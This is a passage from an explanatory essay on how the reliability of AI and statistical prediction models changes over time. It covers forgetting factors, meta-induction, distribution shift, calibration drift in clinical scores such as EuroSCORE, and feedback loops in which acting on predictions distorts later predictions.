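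Much of this conflict disappears with enough data. At 2,000 predictions a month, the sampling error of a one-month average is only half a percentage point, so a fall of 15 points would be obvious at once. A rule such as "use the last three months" is therefore hard to judge without knowing the number of cases, and the alarm limits on control charts depend on that number.

A forgetting factor avoids the sharp edge of a window, where a case counts fully one day and not at all the next. It is a number λ between 0 and 1 by which the hospital multiplies its old counts before it adds each month's results. With s correct predictions and f errors in the new month, the Beta distribution from the previous section changes from Beta(a, b) to

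Beta(λa + s, λb + f).

With λ = 0.9, a result from a year ago has 28 per cent of the weight of a new one, and a result from three years ago has about 2 per cent. Setting λ to 1 restores the original calculation, in which results don't lose weight as they age.

In the example, the estimate with λ = 0.9 falls below 90 per cent in the fourth month of the decline. A plain 19-month average has about the same random variation but would not fall below 90 per cent until the seventh month. The forgetting factor does better here because it uses many old cases to steady the estimate while giving the newest ones the most influence. It also limits how certain the hospital can become, because at 20 predictions a month the two counts in the Beta distribution can never add up to more than 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200, however long the model has been in use. This limit is appropriate if the process may be changing,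 since a good result from 2023 should not make anyone nearly certain that the model is reliable today.

No value of λ suits every process. A low value suits a process that changes often, but the hospital is also trying to find out how often its process will change.

### Similar cases and recent cases

Age is only a rough guide to relevance. For a model that predicts hospital admissions for flu, accuracy last January may be a better guide to accuracy this January than accuracy last July is, yet every forgetting factor below 1 gives July more weight. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, notes that reliability is commonly understood as a high success rate "in some relevant domain of situations". For an AI model, that domain has to be defined by kinds of input as well as dates.

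If every possible input counts, hardly any image classifier is reliable. Most possible arrangements of pixels are meaningless static, and few classifiers have an "I don't know" option. They can also misclassify realistic pictures. Michael Alcorn and colleagues showed in 2019 that a classifier which recognised vehicles in their usual positions got 97 per cent of possible poses wrong, and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Yet it still seems possible to be justified in believing such a classifier about an upright bus. One proposal is therefore to measure reliability over a local range of plausible inputs similar to the one at hand.

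The proposal also limits the range of cases by content. If a classifier reports a hammer, the relevant cases are those in which it reported a hammer and those in which it should have. Including the second group means that missed hammers count against the classifier.

Judging a process on a narrower range of cases can greatly change how reliable it appears. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classified faces by gender and found accuracy of around 99 per cent for white men but as low as 65.3 per cent for the group that fared worst. An average over everyone would understate accuracy for white men and greatly overstate it for that group.

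Choosing the range is difficult, though. One could measure the distance between two cases by dividing their difference on each variable by the amount that variable typically varies, then adding up the results. This stops a gap of £1,000 in income from outweighing a gap of ten years in age. But someone still has to choose the variables and decide how far is too far. A range that is too wide mixes the group the process predicts well with the group it predicts badly. A range that contains only the case itself has a success rate of either 0 or 100 per cent, so "reliable" just means "correct".

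A standard example of the second danger is a person who multiplies numbers by adding them. The method works for 2 × 2 and would count as perfectly reliable if the range contained only that problem. Evaluators therefore have to choose the range without looking at which answers were right. The training data cannot determine the range either, because developers often leave out ordinary cases, as happened with the face classifiers.

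Despite these problems, a difference in conditions is a better reason than age for discounting old results. If reliability is a tendency in the conditions of use, an old result should count to the extent that it came from conditions like today's. Recent results usually did, and some older ones may have too. This is a principled answer to Frise's question, at least for prediction processes. However, it depends on knowing which conditions matter, and people often learn that from a failure.

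It also uses up data quickly. Of the 60 cases in the three-month window above, perhaps six would come from a group that makes up a tenth of the patients. Even if the model got all six right, its true accuracy for that group could be as low as 61 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

### Why past success proves nothing about the future

Using any window, forgetting factor or local range means assuming that the next cases will resemble the chosen past ones. In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky ask what could justify that assumption. Developers can't justify it by pointing out that earlier models kept working after deployment, because inferring that a new model will probably work too relies on the same assumption. David Hume identified this circularity in the eighteenth century, and it still applies to machine learning.

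Statistical theory does not remove the circularity, because its standard guarantee holds only if the distribution stays the same. Some newer methods allow several distributions, but only if the relation between inputs and labels stays stable across them. Spelda and Stritecky point out that both assumptions are claims about uniformity, which only experience could support. They conclude that reliability in future conditions cannot be justified without circularity.

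A long record can't prove that a model will stay reliable, but this limit applies equally to our expectations about bridges, bread and the sunrise. We still have to rely on experience, since a hospital that refused to learn from it could not treat anyone. The limit therefore gives no reason to trust a model with a stable record less than one that has just started failing.

Spelda and Stritecky's alternative is meta-induction, which comes from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. It applies induction to the prediction methods themselves and gives more weight to those that have succeeded so far. Schurz had given up trying to show that any method will be reliable, and proposed meta-induction as a strategy that would do almost as well as the best method available, whatever the future turned out to be like.

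Suppose m rival methods each make a prediction in every round and afterwards receive a score between 0 and 1. After n rounds, method i has a total score of Sᵢ, and its weight is

wᵢ = e^(η × Sᵢ), where η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1)).

The combined prediction for the next round is the weighted average of the individual predictions. With five methods and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.11. If one method has a total score of 900 and the other four have 880 each, the first method's weight is nearly ten times that of each of the others, and about 71 per cent of the total weight.

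Schurz's result limits the strategy's regret, which is the gap between the average score of the best single method and that of the combined prediction. For suitable scoring rules (the loss has to be convex, as squared error is),

regret ≤ 1.78 × √(ln m / n).

With five methods and 1,000 rounds, the combination's average score is at most about 0.07 below that of the best method. If the best method has averaged 0.90, the combination has averaged at least 0.83. This bound is about 0.23 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000, and it shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. It is a theorem that holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary, so Schurz avoids Hume's circle because he does not need to assume that the future resembles the past.

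Meta-induction guarantees only that a hospital's predictions will be nearly as accurate as those of the best available method, which may be poor. If all five models are right about 60 per cent of the time, meta-induction will not produce the 90 per cent that the hospital needs. It can help the hospital choose between models, but not determine whether any of them is good enough to use. Spelda and Stritecky accept this limit, and say that trust based on such a strategy rests on "optimality" instead of reliability.

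It also needs observed outcomes, because predictions can't be scored without them. Spelda and Stritecky discuss machine-learning reconstructions of black holes and ancient climates, which nobody can compare with the original. In medicine, outcomes are more often delayed. A model that predicts five-year survival can't be fully scored until five years after its first predictions, and late scores increase regret in the short run. The outcomes must also come from a source other than the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Roxanne, a driver who checks her fuel gauge by reading it, believing it, and counting the reading as correct. A hospital that recorded its model's outputs as the true diagnoses would likewise build up a perfect record that gave no evidence of the model's accuracy.

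The last difficulty is that Schurz's weights depend on total scores since the beginning, so a method that was good for years keeps its influence long after it has declined. Suppose model A is the one from the example, which averages 0.95 for 36 months and 0.80 afterwards, and model B scores a steady 0.90. At 20 predictions a month, A has about 96 per cent of the weight when its decline begins. Nine months later it still has about 80 per cent, and B's weight does not match A's until the eighteenth month, which is also when A's all-time average falls to the hospital's threshold.

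This slow response is compatible with the bound, which compares the combination with the best single method over the whole record. Over those 54 months, A and B are tied at 0.90. A hospital that switched from A to B after 36 months would have averaged 0.93, but the theorem does not guarantee that the combination will come close to the score of a well-timed switch. Discounting old scores with a forgetting factor would move the weight to B sooner, but Schurz's bound is for scores that are not discounted.

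## Why do unchanged models lose accuracy, and by how much?

The hospital model in the previous section dropped from 95 to 80 per cent accuracy for no stated reason. Since an unchanged model normally gives the same output for the same input, it can become less accurate only if it is given different cases, if similar cases start to have different outcomes, or if staff record the inputs differently.

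Let x stand for the inputs, such as a patient's age and test results, and y for the outcome. A model's expected error depends on the joint distribution P(x, y), which is how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. There are two ways to factor it:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y).

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines three types of distribution shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes, but the chance of the outcome for given inputs, P(y|x), stays the same. Under label shift, the frequency of the outcome, P(y), changes, but the mix of inputs among people with the same outcome, P(x|y), stays the same. Under concept shift, P(y|x) changes.

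### Different patients

Suppose a model predicts falls from age alone and has learned the exact risk at each age. If the hospital starts to admit younger patients (a covariate shift), its predicted risks are still correct, but its AUC can change. On a ward where everyone is 80, the AUC would be 0.5 because the model would give every patient the same risk.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that 104 models of cardiovascular disease had a median AUC of 0.76 in the data used to develop them and 0.64 in data from clinical trials. About a third of the drop seems to have occurred because the trial patients were more alike, which made them harder to rank.

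No real model has learned P(y|x) exactly, though. Models tend to be least accurate for kinds of patient that were rare in their training data, so a shift towards those patients produces wrong predictions.

### A rarer disease

Label shift can make an alarm unreliable even if it still tells sick people from healthy ones as well as before. Suppose an alarm goes off for 80 per cent of patients with a disease (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90 per cent of those without it (its specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 patients as the disease becomes rarer.

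| | 20% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 160 | 40 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 30% |
| Missed cases | 40 | 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 89.5% |

Most alarms are now false, yet overall accuracy has risen slightly. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would think the alarm had improved. As with the criminality classifier, the share of alarms that are correct may be lower in ordinary use than in a test set with many positive cases. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning for pathology.

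If the model gives probabilities, Bayes' theorem shows how wrong they become. The odds of disease for every patient must be multiplied by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old ones:

(0.05/0.95) / (0.20/0.80) ≈ 0.21.

If the old model gives a patient a 50 per cent risk, the patient's odds of 1 become 0.21, which is a risk of about 17 per cent.

### Different outcomes for the same patient

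Under concept shift, a patient who would have died after an operation in 2001 might survive the same operation in 2011 because anaesthesia and aftercare have improved. P(y|x) can also change when the disease is redefined, or when doctors act on the model's warnings and prevent what it predicted.

These types of shift are hard to separate in practice. A change in prevalence also changes P(y|x), as the 50 per cent patient shows, and better surgery lowers both the death rate P(y) and each patient's risk. Hospitals also tend to take on different patients as treatment improves.

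### Different records of the same patient

A medical model uses only what someone has recorded about a patient. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a severe form of a heart condition, and 30 per cent of them die. Another 20 per cent have a mild form, and 12 per cent of them die. Among the remaining 70 per cent of patients, 5 per cent die. At first, doctors record only the severe form. A model trained on their notes learns a risk of death of 30 per cent for patients whose records list the condition and 6.6 per cent for the rest.

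Then the hospital introduces a checklist, and doctors start recording the mild form too. The model now assigns a 30 per cent risk to three times as many patients. Its average prediction rises from 8.9 to 13.6 per cent, although the same number of patients die. Van Calster and colleagues make the general point that better measurement of the inputs can make a model perform worse.

Changes in equipment can also reduce a model's accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that learned to predict hip fractures from 17,587 X-rays and reached an AUC of 0.78. When the researchers matched fracture and non-fracture cases on factors such as age, weight and pain, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the cases on details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. A model like this could lose much of its apparent skill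 if the hospital bought new scanners. Yousef and colleagues describe similar risks in pathology, where laboratories differ in how they fix, stain and scan tissue.

### Level drift and structural drift

For someone who has to decide what to do about a failing model, it often matters less which factor of P(x, y) changed than which part of the model is now wrong. Many medical models are logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs to get the log-odds of the outcome:

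log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ.

The intercept α sets the baseline risk, and each weight β determines how much an input raises or lowers it. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes level drift, in which the baseline risk changes but the weights stay correct, from structural drift, in which the weights no longer fit and changing α cannot correct them.

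The pure label shift above is an example of level drift. It multiplies everyone's odds by 0.21, which is the same as lowering α by 1.56. Like halving every prediction, this leaves the AUC unchanged, so a model can keep its discrimination for years while its probabilities become steadily more misleading.

To find out which kind of drift has occurred, researchers fit a second regression to new cases, with the old model's log-odds as its only input:

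log-odds of the observed outcome = a + b × (log-odds from the old model).

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. If a has moved but b is still about 1, the usual interpretation is level drift. A slope well away from 1 suggests the weights are wrong. But the test is coarse, because b is a single number for the whole model. If one risk factor has become more dangerous and another less so, the two errors can cancel and leave b close to 1.

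### Kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis and colleagues (2017) trained seven models to predict which patients would develop acute kidney injury in hospital. The models included several kinds of regression, a random forest and a neural network. They trained the models on patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, then tested them on patients from each later year up to 2012.

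Discrimination stayed stable, with AUCs of about 0.75 throughout, but calibration worsened, and all seven models came to predict too many injuries. Over the period, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 per cent. A model that kept predicting 7.7 per cent on average would have overestimated the risk by about a quarter. Later patients were also older and more likely to have cancer and diabetes, so the overestimate may have been larger than the falling injury rate alone would suggest.

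Overprediction grew year by year in the regressions but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. Davis and colleagues linked the general overprediction to the falling injury rate, and the differences between methods to changes in how particular risk factors related to injury. In her thesis on the same hospitals, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), Davis found a similar pattern in models of death within 30 days of admission, though one type of regression that keeps its weights small drifted about as little as the random forest.

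Logistic regression can stay better calibrated over time than machine learning models. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (2025) describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept calibration slopes of about 1 on later patients. Random forests and boosted trees had slopes between 0.88 and 0.93, so their predictions were too extreme.

### EuroSCORE

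The best-known case of calibration drift is EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery. Its developers built it in 1999 from the records of 14,781 patients in eight European countries, according to the review *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery* (2026). Van Calster and colleagues report that researchers later checked it against 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

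| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted mortality | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed mortality | 4.1% | 2.8% |

The score overestimated mortality from the start, and the gap widened as predicted risk rose and actual mortality fell. Predicted risk rose because surgeons took on patients with more risk factors, such as greater age and recent heart attacks. If the risk for patients with the same score had stayed constant, mortality would have risen in proportion, from 4.1 to about 5.6 per cent. Instead it fell to 2.8 per cent, so the risk at a given score had roughly halved in ten years. More thorough recording of risk factors could account for part of this, as in the checklist example. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

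Analysing these operations, Hickey and colleagues attributed much of the problem to falling baseline risk, which is level drift, but the weights also changed. *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2013) let the weights vary over time. The effect of urgent surgery stayed fairly stable, while poor function of the heart's left ventricle and surgery on the thoracic aorta came to add less risk than the fixed model assumed.

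The gap also widened within age groups, so an ageing population cannot explain all of it. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* covers a national series from 2002 to 2016. Among patients in their seventies, the average predicted risk rose from 7.9 to 10.6 per cent while mortality fell from 5.1 to 3.0 per cent. Among those aged 80 or over, the average predicted risk rose only slightly, from 14.2 to 15.0 per cent, while mortality halved from 8.9 to 4.4 per cent.

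### Has its successor decayed too?

EuroSCORE II, which replaced the old score in 2012, was built on data from 22,381 patients who had surgery in 43 countries in the early summer of 2010. Recent studies disagree on whether it predicts too many deaths or too few. It predicted too many in two studies from the Netherlands. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2023) examined 103,404 operations of all kinds, and *External validation of EuroSCORE I and II* covered 2,569 patients with infected heart valves or linings. EuroSCORE II predicted too few deaths in three papers from 2026: *Factors Associated with Hospital Length of Stay After Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting*, *Early Mortality in Reoperative Cardiac Surgery*, and *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk*, which comes from a Latin American centre 2,600 metres above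 sea level.

| Patients | Observed deaths divided by predicted deaths |
|---|---|
| All adult heart surgery, Netherlands, 2013–2019 | 0.50 to 0.95, by quarter |
| Surgery for heart infections, Netherlands, 2013–2021 | 0.69 |
| Bypass surgery | 1.44 |
| Repeat heart surgery | 1.46 |
| Latin American centre | 1.96 to 2.79, by level of predicted risk |

Although these figures all come from years after 2010, they may reflect a poor fit from the start rather than decay. A hospital with a ratio of 2 may always have differed from the European average in its patients, operations or quality of care. Only a study that follows the same population over time can distinguish between the two explanations.

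The Dutch study found no clear decay in the score's performance over seven years, even though the share of planned operations fell from 75 to 54 per cent and the share of patients with recent heart attacks rose from 19 to 23 per cent. The average AUC was 0.86 and slopes were around 1, but the score overestimated mortality throughout. Each quarter contained only about 103 deaths, so much of the spread between 0.50 and 0.95 is probably noise. The score may have lost its calibration between 2010 and 2013, or it may never have suited Dutch hospitals.

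The infection study compared the old and new scores on the same patients. Observed deaths were 37% of the number the old score predicted and 69% of the number the new one predicted, although both ranked patients about equally well (AUCs of 0.73 and 0.72). The old score may have overpredicted more because it had drifted further, but the scores also differ in their inputs and weights.

An average can also hide errors in opposite directions. Mastroiacovo, Bonomi and colleagues (2023), in *Is EuroSCORE II still a reliable predictor for cardiac surgery mortality*, studied 4,034 patients at a heart centre in Milan between 2016 and 2022. Among planned operations, the score overestimated the risk of death for the patients it rated safest. Among urgent and emergency operations, it greatly underestimated the risk for patients with a predicted risk above 10 per cent. The centre's work differed greatly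 from the score's original 2010 data, with simple bypass operations making up 16.7 per cent of cases rather than 46.7 per cent. The urgent and emergency group had only about 330 patients, so the size of the error there is uncertain.

EuroSCORE II's original weights may still be useful for bypass patients. *Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120-day mortality after coronary artery bypass grafting* (Roefs, Sartipy and colleagues, 2026) kept those weights and estimated only a new intercept and a single multiplier from 45,016 Dutch operations. With one small addition for age and sex, the refitted score was better calibrated than the original on 16,374 Swedish operations. The refit also changed the outcome from death in hospital to death within 120 days, so the improvement doesn't measure how far the original had drifted.

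### Intensive care in Silesia

Liberski and colleagues looked for both kinds of drift in a single registry. It covers 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units in and around the Polish region of Silesia from September 2010 to January 2020, and its definitions did not change during that time. The researchers divided the admissions into five equal groups by date. For each of 48 characteristics, such as age, cancer or cardiac arrest, they tested whether its association with death differed between the groups.

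After a correction for multiple testing, 22 of the 48 associations had changed. Of these, 21 rose in some periods and fell in others. Only the association between cancer and death changed steadily. Patients with cancer had about the same odds of dying as other patients in the first period, and about half the odds by the last (the odds ratio fell from 0.96 to 0.46).

Either better cancer treatment or a change in who supplied the data could explain that. The number of units contributing to the registry fell from 29 to 15, and a regional cancer unit supplied a larger share of the data. Once Liberski and colleagues adjusted for the unit, the change for cancer was no longer statistically significant. Of the original 22 changes, only six remained after they adjusted for both the unit and the patients' other recorded characteristics.

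Changes in how often a diagnosis is recorded can matter even when its definition stays fixed, as with high blood pressure. A recorded diagnosis was associated with lower odds of death in the first period and slightly higher odds from the second period onwards. Liberski and colleagues consider it implausible that the biology of high blood pressure had reversed. Meanwhile, the share of patients with the diagnosis on file had risen from 37.5 to 61.1 per cent, so these patients were no longer a select group who might have been in better condition than the rest.

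Liberski and colleagues also built a prediction model from 37 of the characteristics. They fitted it on the earliest period and tested it on the second, then refitted it on the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. The AUC on unseen patients was between 0.75 and 0.80, and the slopes were between 0.99 and 1.19. In the last period the model predicted that 44.4 per cent of patients would die, and 40.5 per cent did. The intercept was −0.204, so a patient with a predicted risk of 50 per cent had an actual risk of about 45 per cent. They conclude that the model suffered level drift, not structural drift.

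That conclusion is reasonable on average, but 15 of the 37 associations had changed even after adjustment for one another. The model stayed accurate overall because some of the changes offset others, which may not help a patient whose main risk factor is among those affected. Because the model was refitted during the test, no version was ten years old. The final version was fitted to patients admitted up to November 2016 and tested on patients from the following three years, so the study cannot support its claim that a full rebuild is unnecessary over ten years.

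The fall in mortality also depends on 921 records whose outcome code nobody could explain. Liberski and colleagues counted these patients as survivors, which is probably right, since other fields describe them as discharged in good condition. But 756 of them are in the last period, where they make up 15 per cent of admissions. Without them, mortality in that period would be about 47.6 per cent, higher than in any earlier period.

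### Models that held up

Some models have kept working for years without changes. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, tested models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals with about 370,000 cases in total. They trained the models on earlier years and tested them on data up to 2021. The AUCs did not differ significantly from year to year, and alerts did not surge during the pandemic. By contrast, sepsis alerts at another hospital more than doubled during the pandemic, and the hospital shut the service down.

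Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis but not for kidney injury. To see whether this mattered, Cabanillas Silva and colleagues calculated each model's net benefit, which weighs correct alarms against false ones. If a doctor would treat anyone whose risk is at least t, then

net benefit = (correct alarms / N) − (false alarms / N) × t / (1 − t),

where N is the number of patients. In the example of the rarer disease, with t at 20 per cent, the net benefit falls from 0.14 to about 0.02, so the alarm becomes nearly useless. In the German hospitals, the researchers found no significant difference in net benefit between years. The probabilities had moved, but apparently not enough to matter for decisions at the thresholds they considered.

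Guan and colleagues describe a less reassuring result from Maryland, where researchers used 1.83 million hospital discharge records from 2016 to 2018 to test four models that predicted deaths in hospital. The models remained effective for over a year and then slowly declined. The German study's test data covered only three or four years after training, beginning in 2018 at one hospital and 2019 at the other.

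Reports of stability also depend on what researchers measure. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026) describes an intensive-care model whose AUC stayed above 0.80 on later patients and at other sites, but it also cites an earlier review which found that calibration results were seldom reported for such models. Gulyás-Oldal, Gálóczi and colleagues (2026), in *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, appraised 80 studies of models for antibiotic-resistant infections. All of them reported discrimination, but only 23 per cent assessed calibration. In the other 77 per cent, a model could lose calibration, as EuroSCORE did, and the published results would not show it.

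### Weather, flights and share prices

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest comparison across industries. It uses 32 datasets: temperature and humidity in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, departure delays at 15 US airports, and the closing prices of 11 American shares. Four standard types of model (penalised linear regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) were tested on each dataset, giving 128 pairs of model and dataset.

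For each pair, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time, they picked a random date, trained the model on the preceding year of data, and tested it on data from a later date. They divided the later mean squared error by the error at the time of training, so a ratio of 1 meant that the error had not changed. They found degradation in 91 per cent of the pairs.

The 91 per cent figure describes models that nobody had deployed, and the 128 pairs are not a sample of tools in use, so it can't be read as the share of AI tools that decay. Airports and shares account for 104 of the pairs, and delays at different airports, or the prices of different shares, tend to move together. The researchers also never retrained a model during a simulated deployment, as many companies would. However, they left out datasets with abrupt changes, which would probably have made the results worse.

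The percentage also doesn't measure how much accuracy the models lost. In one analysis, Vela and colleagues counted a model as accurate until its squared error had doubled. If a model explains 80 per cent of the variation in outcomes at first, its squared error is the remaining 20 per cent. When that error doubles to 40 per cent, the model still explains 60 per cent, which may or may not be good enough.

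Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed suddenly. In others, the typical error stayed low but the spread of errors widened. In models predicting waiting times and flight delays, the error rose and fell on a yearly cycle, even though the outcomes showed no obvious seasonal pattern, so a year-old model can do better than a six-month-old one.

Vela and colleagues call all this "AI aging" and argue that changes in the data cannot fully explain it. Their best evidence is that a neural network began to fail after about a year, while a linear regression trained on the same weather data stayed accurate for several years. But if P(x, y) had stayed the same, neither model's expected error could have changed, so the data must have changed even if the outcomes looked steady on a graph. The comparison does show that a shift can make one model fail and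 hardly affect another. For instance, a random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a share price above the highest one in that data, whereas a linear model can.

These were simple models, each trained on a year of data, and the results are weak evidence about the forecasting or trading systems that companies run in 2026. Commercial language models raise a different problem, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 took the same radiology exam twice, several months apart, and gave a different answer 25.5 per cent of the time. That is not decay in an unchanged model, and some of the new answers may have been better. Part of the difference may also be due to chance, since such models can answer the same question differently from one day to the next.

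### What replaying old records leaves out

Nearly all of these measurements are retrospective, meaning that researchers ran a model on stored records and compared its predictions with known outcomes. Such studies are inexpensive and can cover decades, but stored records differ from the data a working model receives. The Silesian researchers had only admissions with a complete clinical record. In the Dutch heart registry, 36 per cent of patients lacked at least one value, and van Dijk and colleagues estimated the missing values statistically. A model at the bedside can use only the data staff have entered by the time it makes a prediction.

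The German hospitals' diagnosis codes for delirium and sepsis did not record when the illness began, so Cabanillas Silva and colleagues could not tell whether a warning came before or after it. If a model had gradually gone from predicting sepsis to only recognising it, its measured accuracy might not have fallen.

A retrospective study cannot establish why a model drifted. Davis and colleagues found that overprediction grew as kidney injuries became rarer, but the patients, their medicines and hospital practices were changing in the same years. EuroSCORE's drift is even harder to explain because surgeons may have used the score itself to decide whom to operate on.

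Yousef and colleagues recommend a middle course that they call silent deployment. The model runs on live cases, but staff don't see its output, so it cannot influence their decisions. This tests the model on incomplete records, new scanners and current patients. But it leaves out the users, who are part of the prediction process, so it can't show whether they would have trusted the model, ignored it or treated their patients differently.

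## Can acting on predictions make later predictions worse?

The drift in the previous section came mostly from outside causes, but a prediction process can also make itself less reliable over time. When hospital staff act on a model's output, they can change what happens to patients. The hospital then uses those patients' outcomes to judge the model and train the next one.

### When treatment works

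Suppose a model correctly predicts that a group of patients has a 30 per cent risk of a heart attack without treatment. Doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 20 per cent, and the treatment halves the risk. Only 15 per cent of the group then have heart attacks, so the model seems to overestimate the risk by a factor of two, although it was right about the risk without treatment.

Retraining turns this apparent error into a real one. The new model assigns these patients a 15 per cent risk, which is below the threshold, so doctors stop treating them and the risk returns to 30 per cent. The next retraining restores the warning, and the one after that removes it again. If the hospital pools the data from all rounds, doctors treat the group in about two rounds out of three and the estimate settles near 20 per cent, which is wrong for both treated and untreated patients.

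The retrained model's 15 per cent would be accurate if the old model stayed in use and doctors kept treating the patients it flagged. It becomes wrong when the hospital replaces the old model. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem, which arises because a score that guides treatment is one of the causes of the outcome, and replacing the score removes that cause.

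Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how treating flagged patients can make a model look less accurate than it is. They took a published model and its patient data, assigned extra treatment to some of the patients it flagged, and changed some of the treated patients' bad outcomes to good ones. The AUC fell sharply as treatment became more common and more effective, although the model's true performance did not change. In further simulations, a rise of 16 percentage points in the treatment rate made the model's sensitivity look about 40 per cent lower than it was, and the share of correct alarms about 65 per cent lower.

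Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions to simulate the damage retraining can do. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that a model predicting death lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity after a single retraining. Using one model can also distort the data for another. A new mortality model lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity if a kidney-injury model was already in use, and two models introduced together reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent. These figures depend on how the researchers simulated the use of the models, so they are better evidence that such losses can happen than of how large they are in real hospitals.

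Lower specificity means more false alarms, whereas the retrained model in the heart-attack example misses patients. A hospital can reduce one kind of error by moving its threshold, but this increases the other.

A prediction can also make the recorded outcome more likely to match it. If a doctor sees a sepsis alert and records sepsis in a doubtful case, a model retrained on that record may learn a false alarm as a true case. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) warned in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* that clinicians who act on an imperfect model change the distribution of future outcomes. *MLHOps* (2023) notes that retraining can then amplify the errors and produce more false positives.

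### Keeping usable outcomes

The most direct remedy is a randomised hold-out, in which the hospital hides the model's output for a few randomly chosen patients and uses their outcomes to test and retrain the model. Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients a year and the hospital hides 50 of those warnings. If none of the 50 patients gets treatment, about 15 will have heart attacks, compared with 7 or 8 if all were treated. The hospital could then estimate the untreated risk with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would require hiding about 230 warnings, which would lead to about 35 extra heart attacks.

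In practice, doctors would treat some of the 50 on their own judgement. That would reduce the harm, but the hold-out would measure the risk under ordinary care rather than the risk without treatment. Ansari and colleagues also point out that hold-outs become harder to justify once the model is part of standard care. A hold-out is much easier to justify while a hospital is still unsure whether its model helps.

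Recording who received a warning and who received treatment places no direct burden on patients. The Mount Sinai team recommended such tracking, and one member, Akhil Vaid, describes "a model-eat-model world" in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* If the hospital knows that everyone in the group had treatment and that the treatment halves the risk, it can infer from an observed rate of 15 per cent that the untreated risk was 30 per cent. But this correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to get from ordinary records because treated and untreated patients differ in unrecorded ways.

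Adding treatment to the model's inputs can make its predictions worse. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so an ordinary regression may learn that treatment raises the risk. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) suggests removing outcomes that treatment may have affected. That would work if doctors treated only some high-risk patients, more or less at random. If they treated all of them, the training data would have no high-risk patients left.

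When the outcome is a diagnosis, a hospital can at least test every patient for it in the same way, whatever the model predicted. T-MACS is a tool used in Manchester to estimate the probability that a patient with chest pain has a heart attack or a related condition, and it can rule these out after one blood test. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* (Reynard, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan to update the tool with data from about 14,000 visits in which doctors had used it. When the hospitals first introduced T-MACS, they required two blood tests three hours apart for every patient, so a low score alone could not lead staff to skip the test that could show it was wrong. However, this requirement also prevented some of the early discharges that the tool was meant to allow.

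### Predictions that come true because people act on them

Although successful treatment makes a good model look bad, a harmful model can look good if its predictions lead hospitals to withhold treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model predicts a 9 per cent chance of survival, but the hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10 per cent chance, so the patient doesn't get it and dies. When the hospital retrains the model on such deaths, the model predicts even lower survival for the next transplant patient.

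van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and the hospital decides to treat only patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The table puts invented numbers on the example, with 100 patients in each group.

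| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

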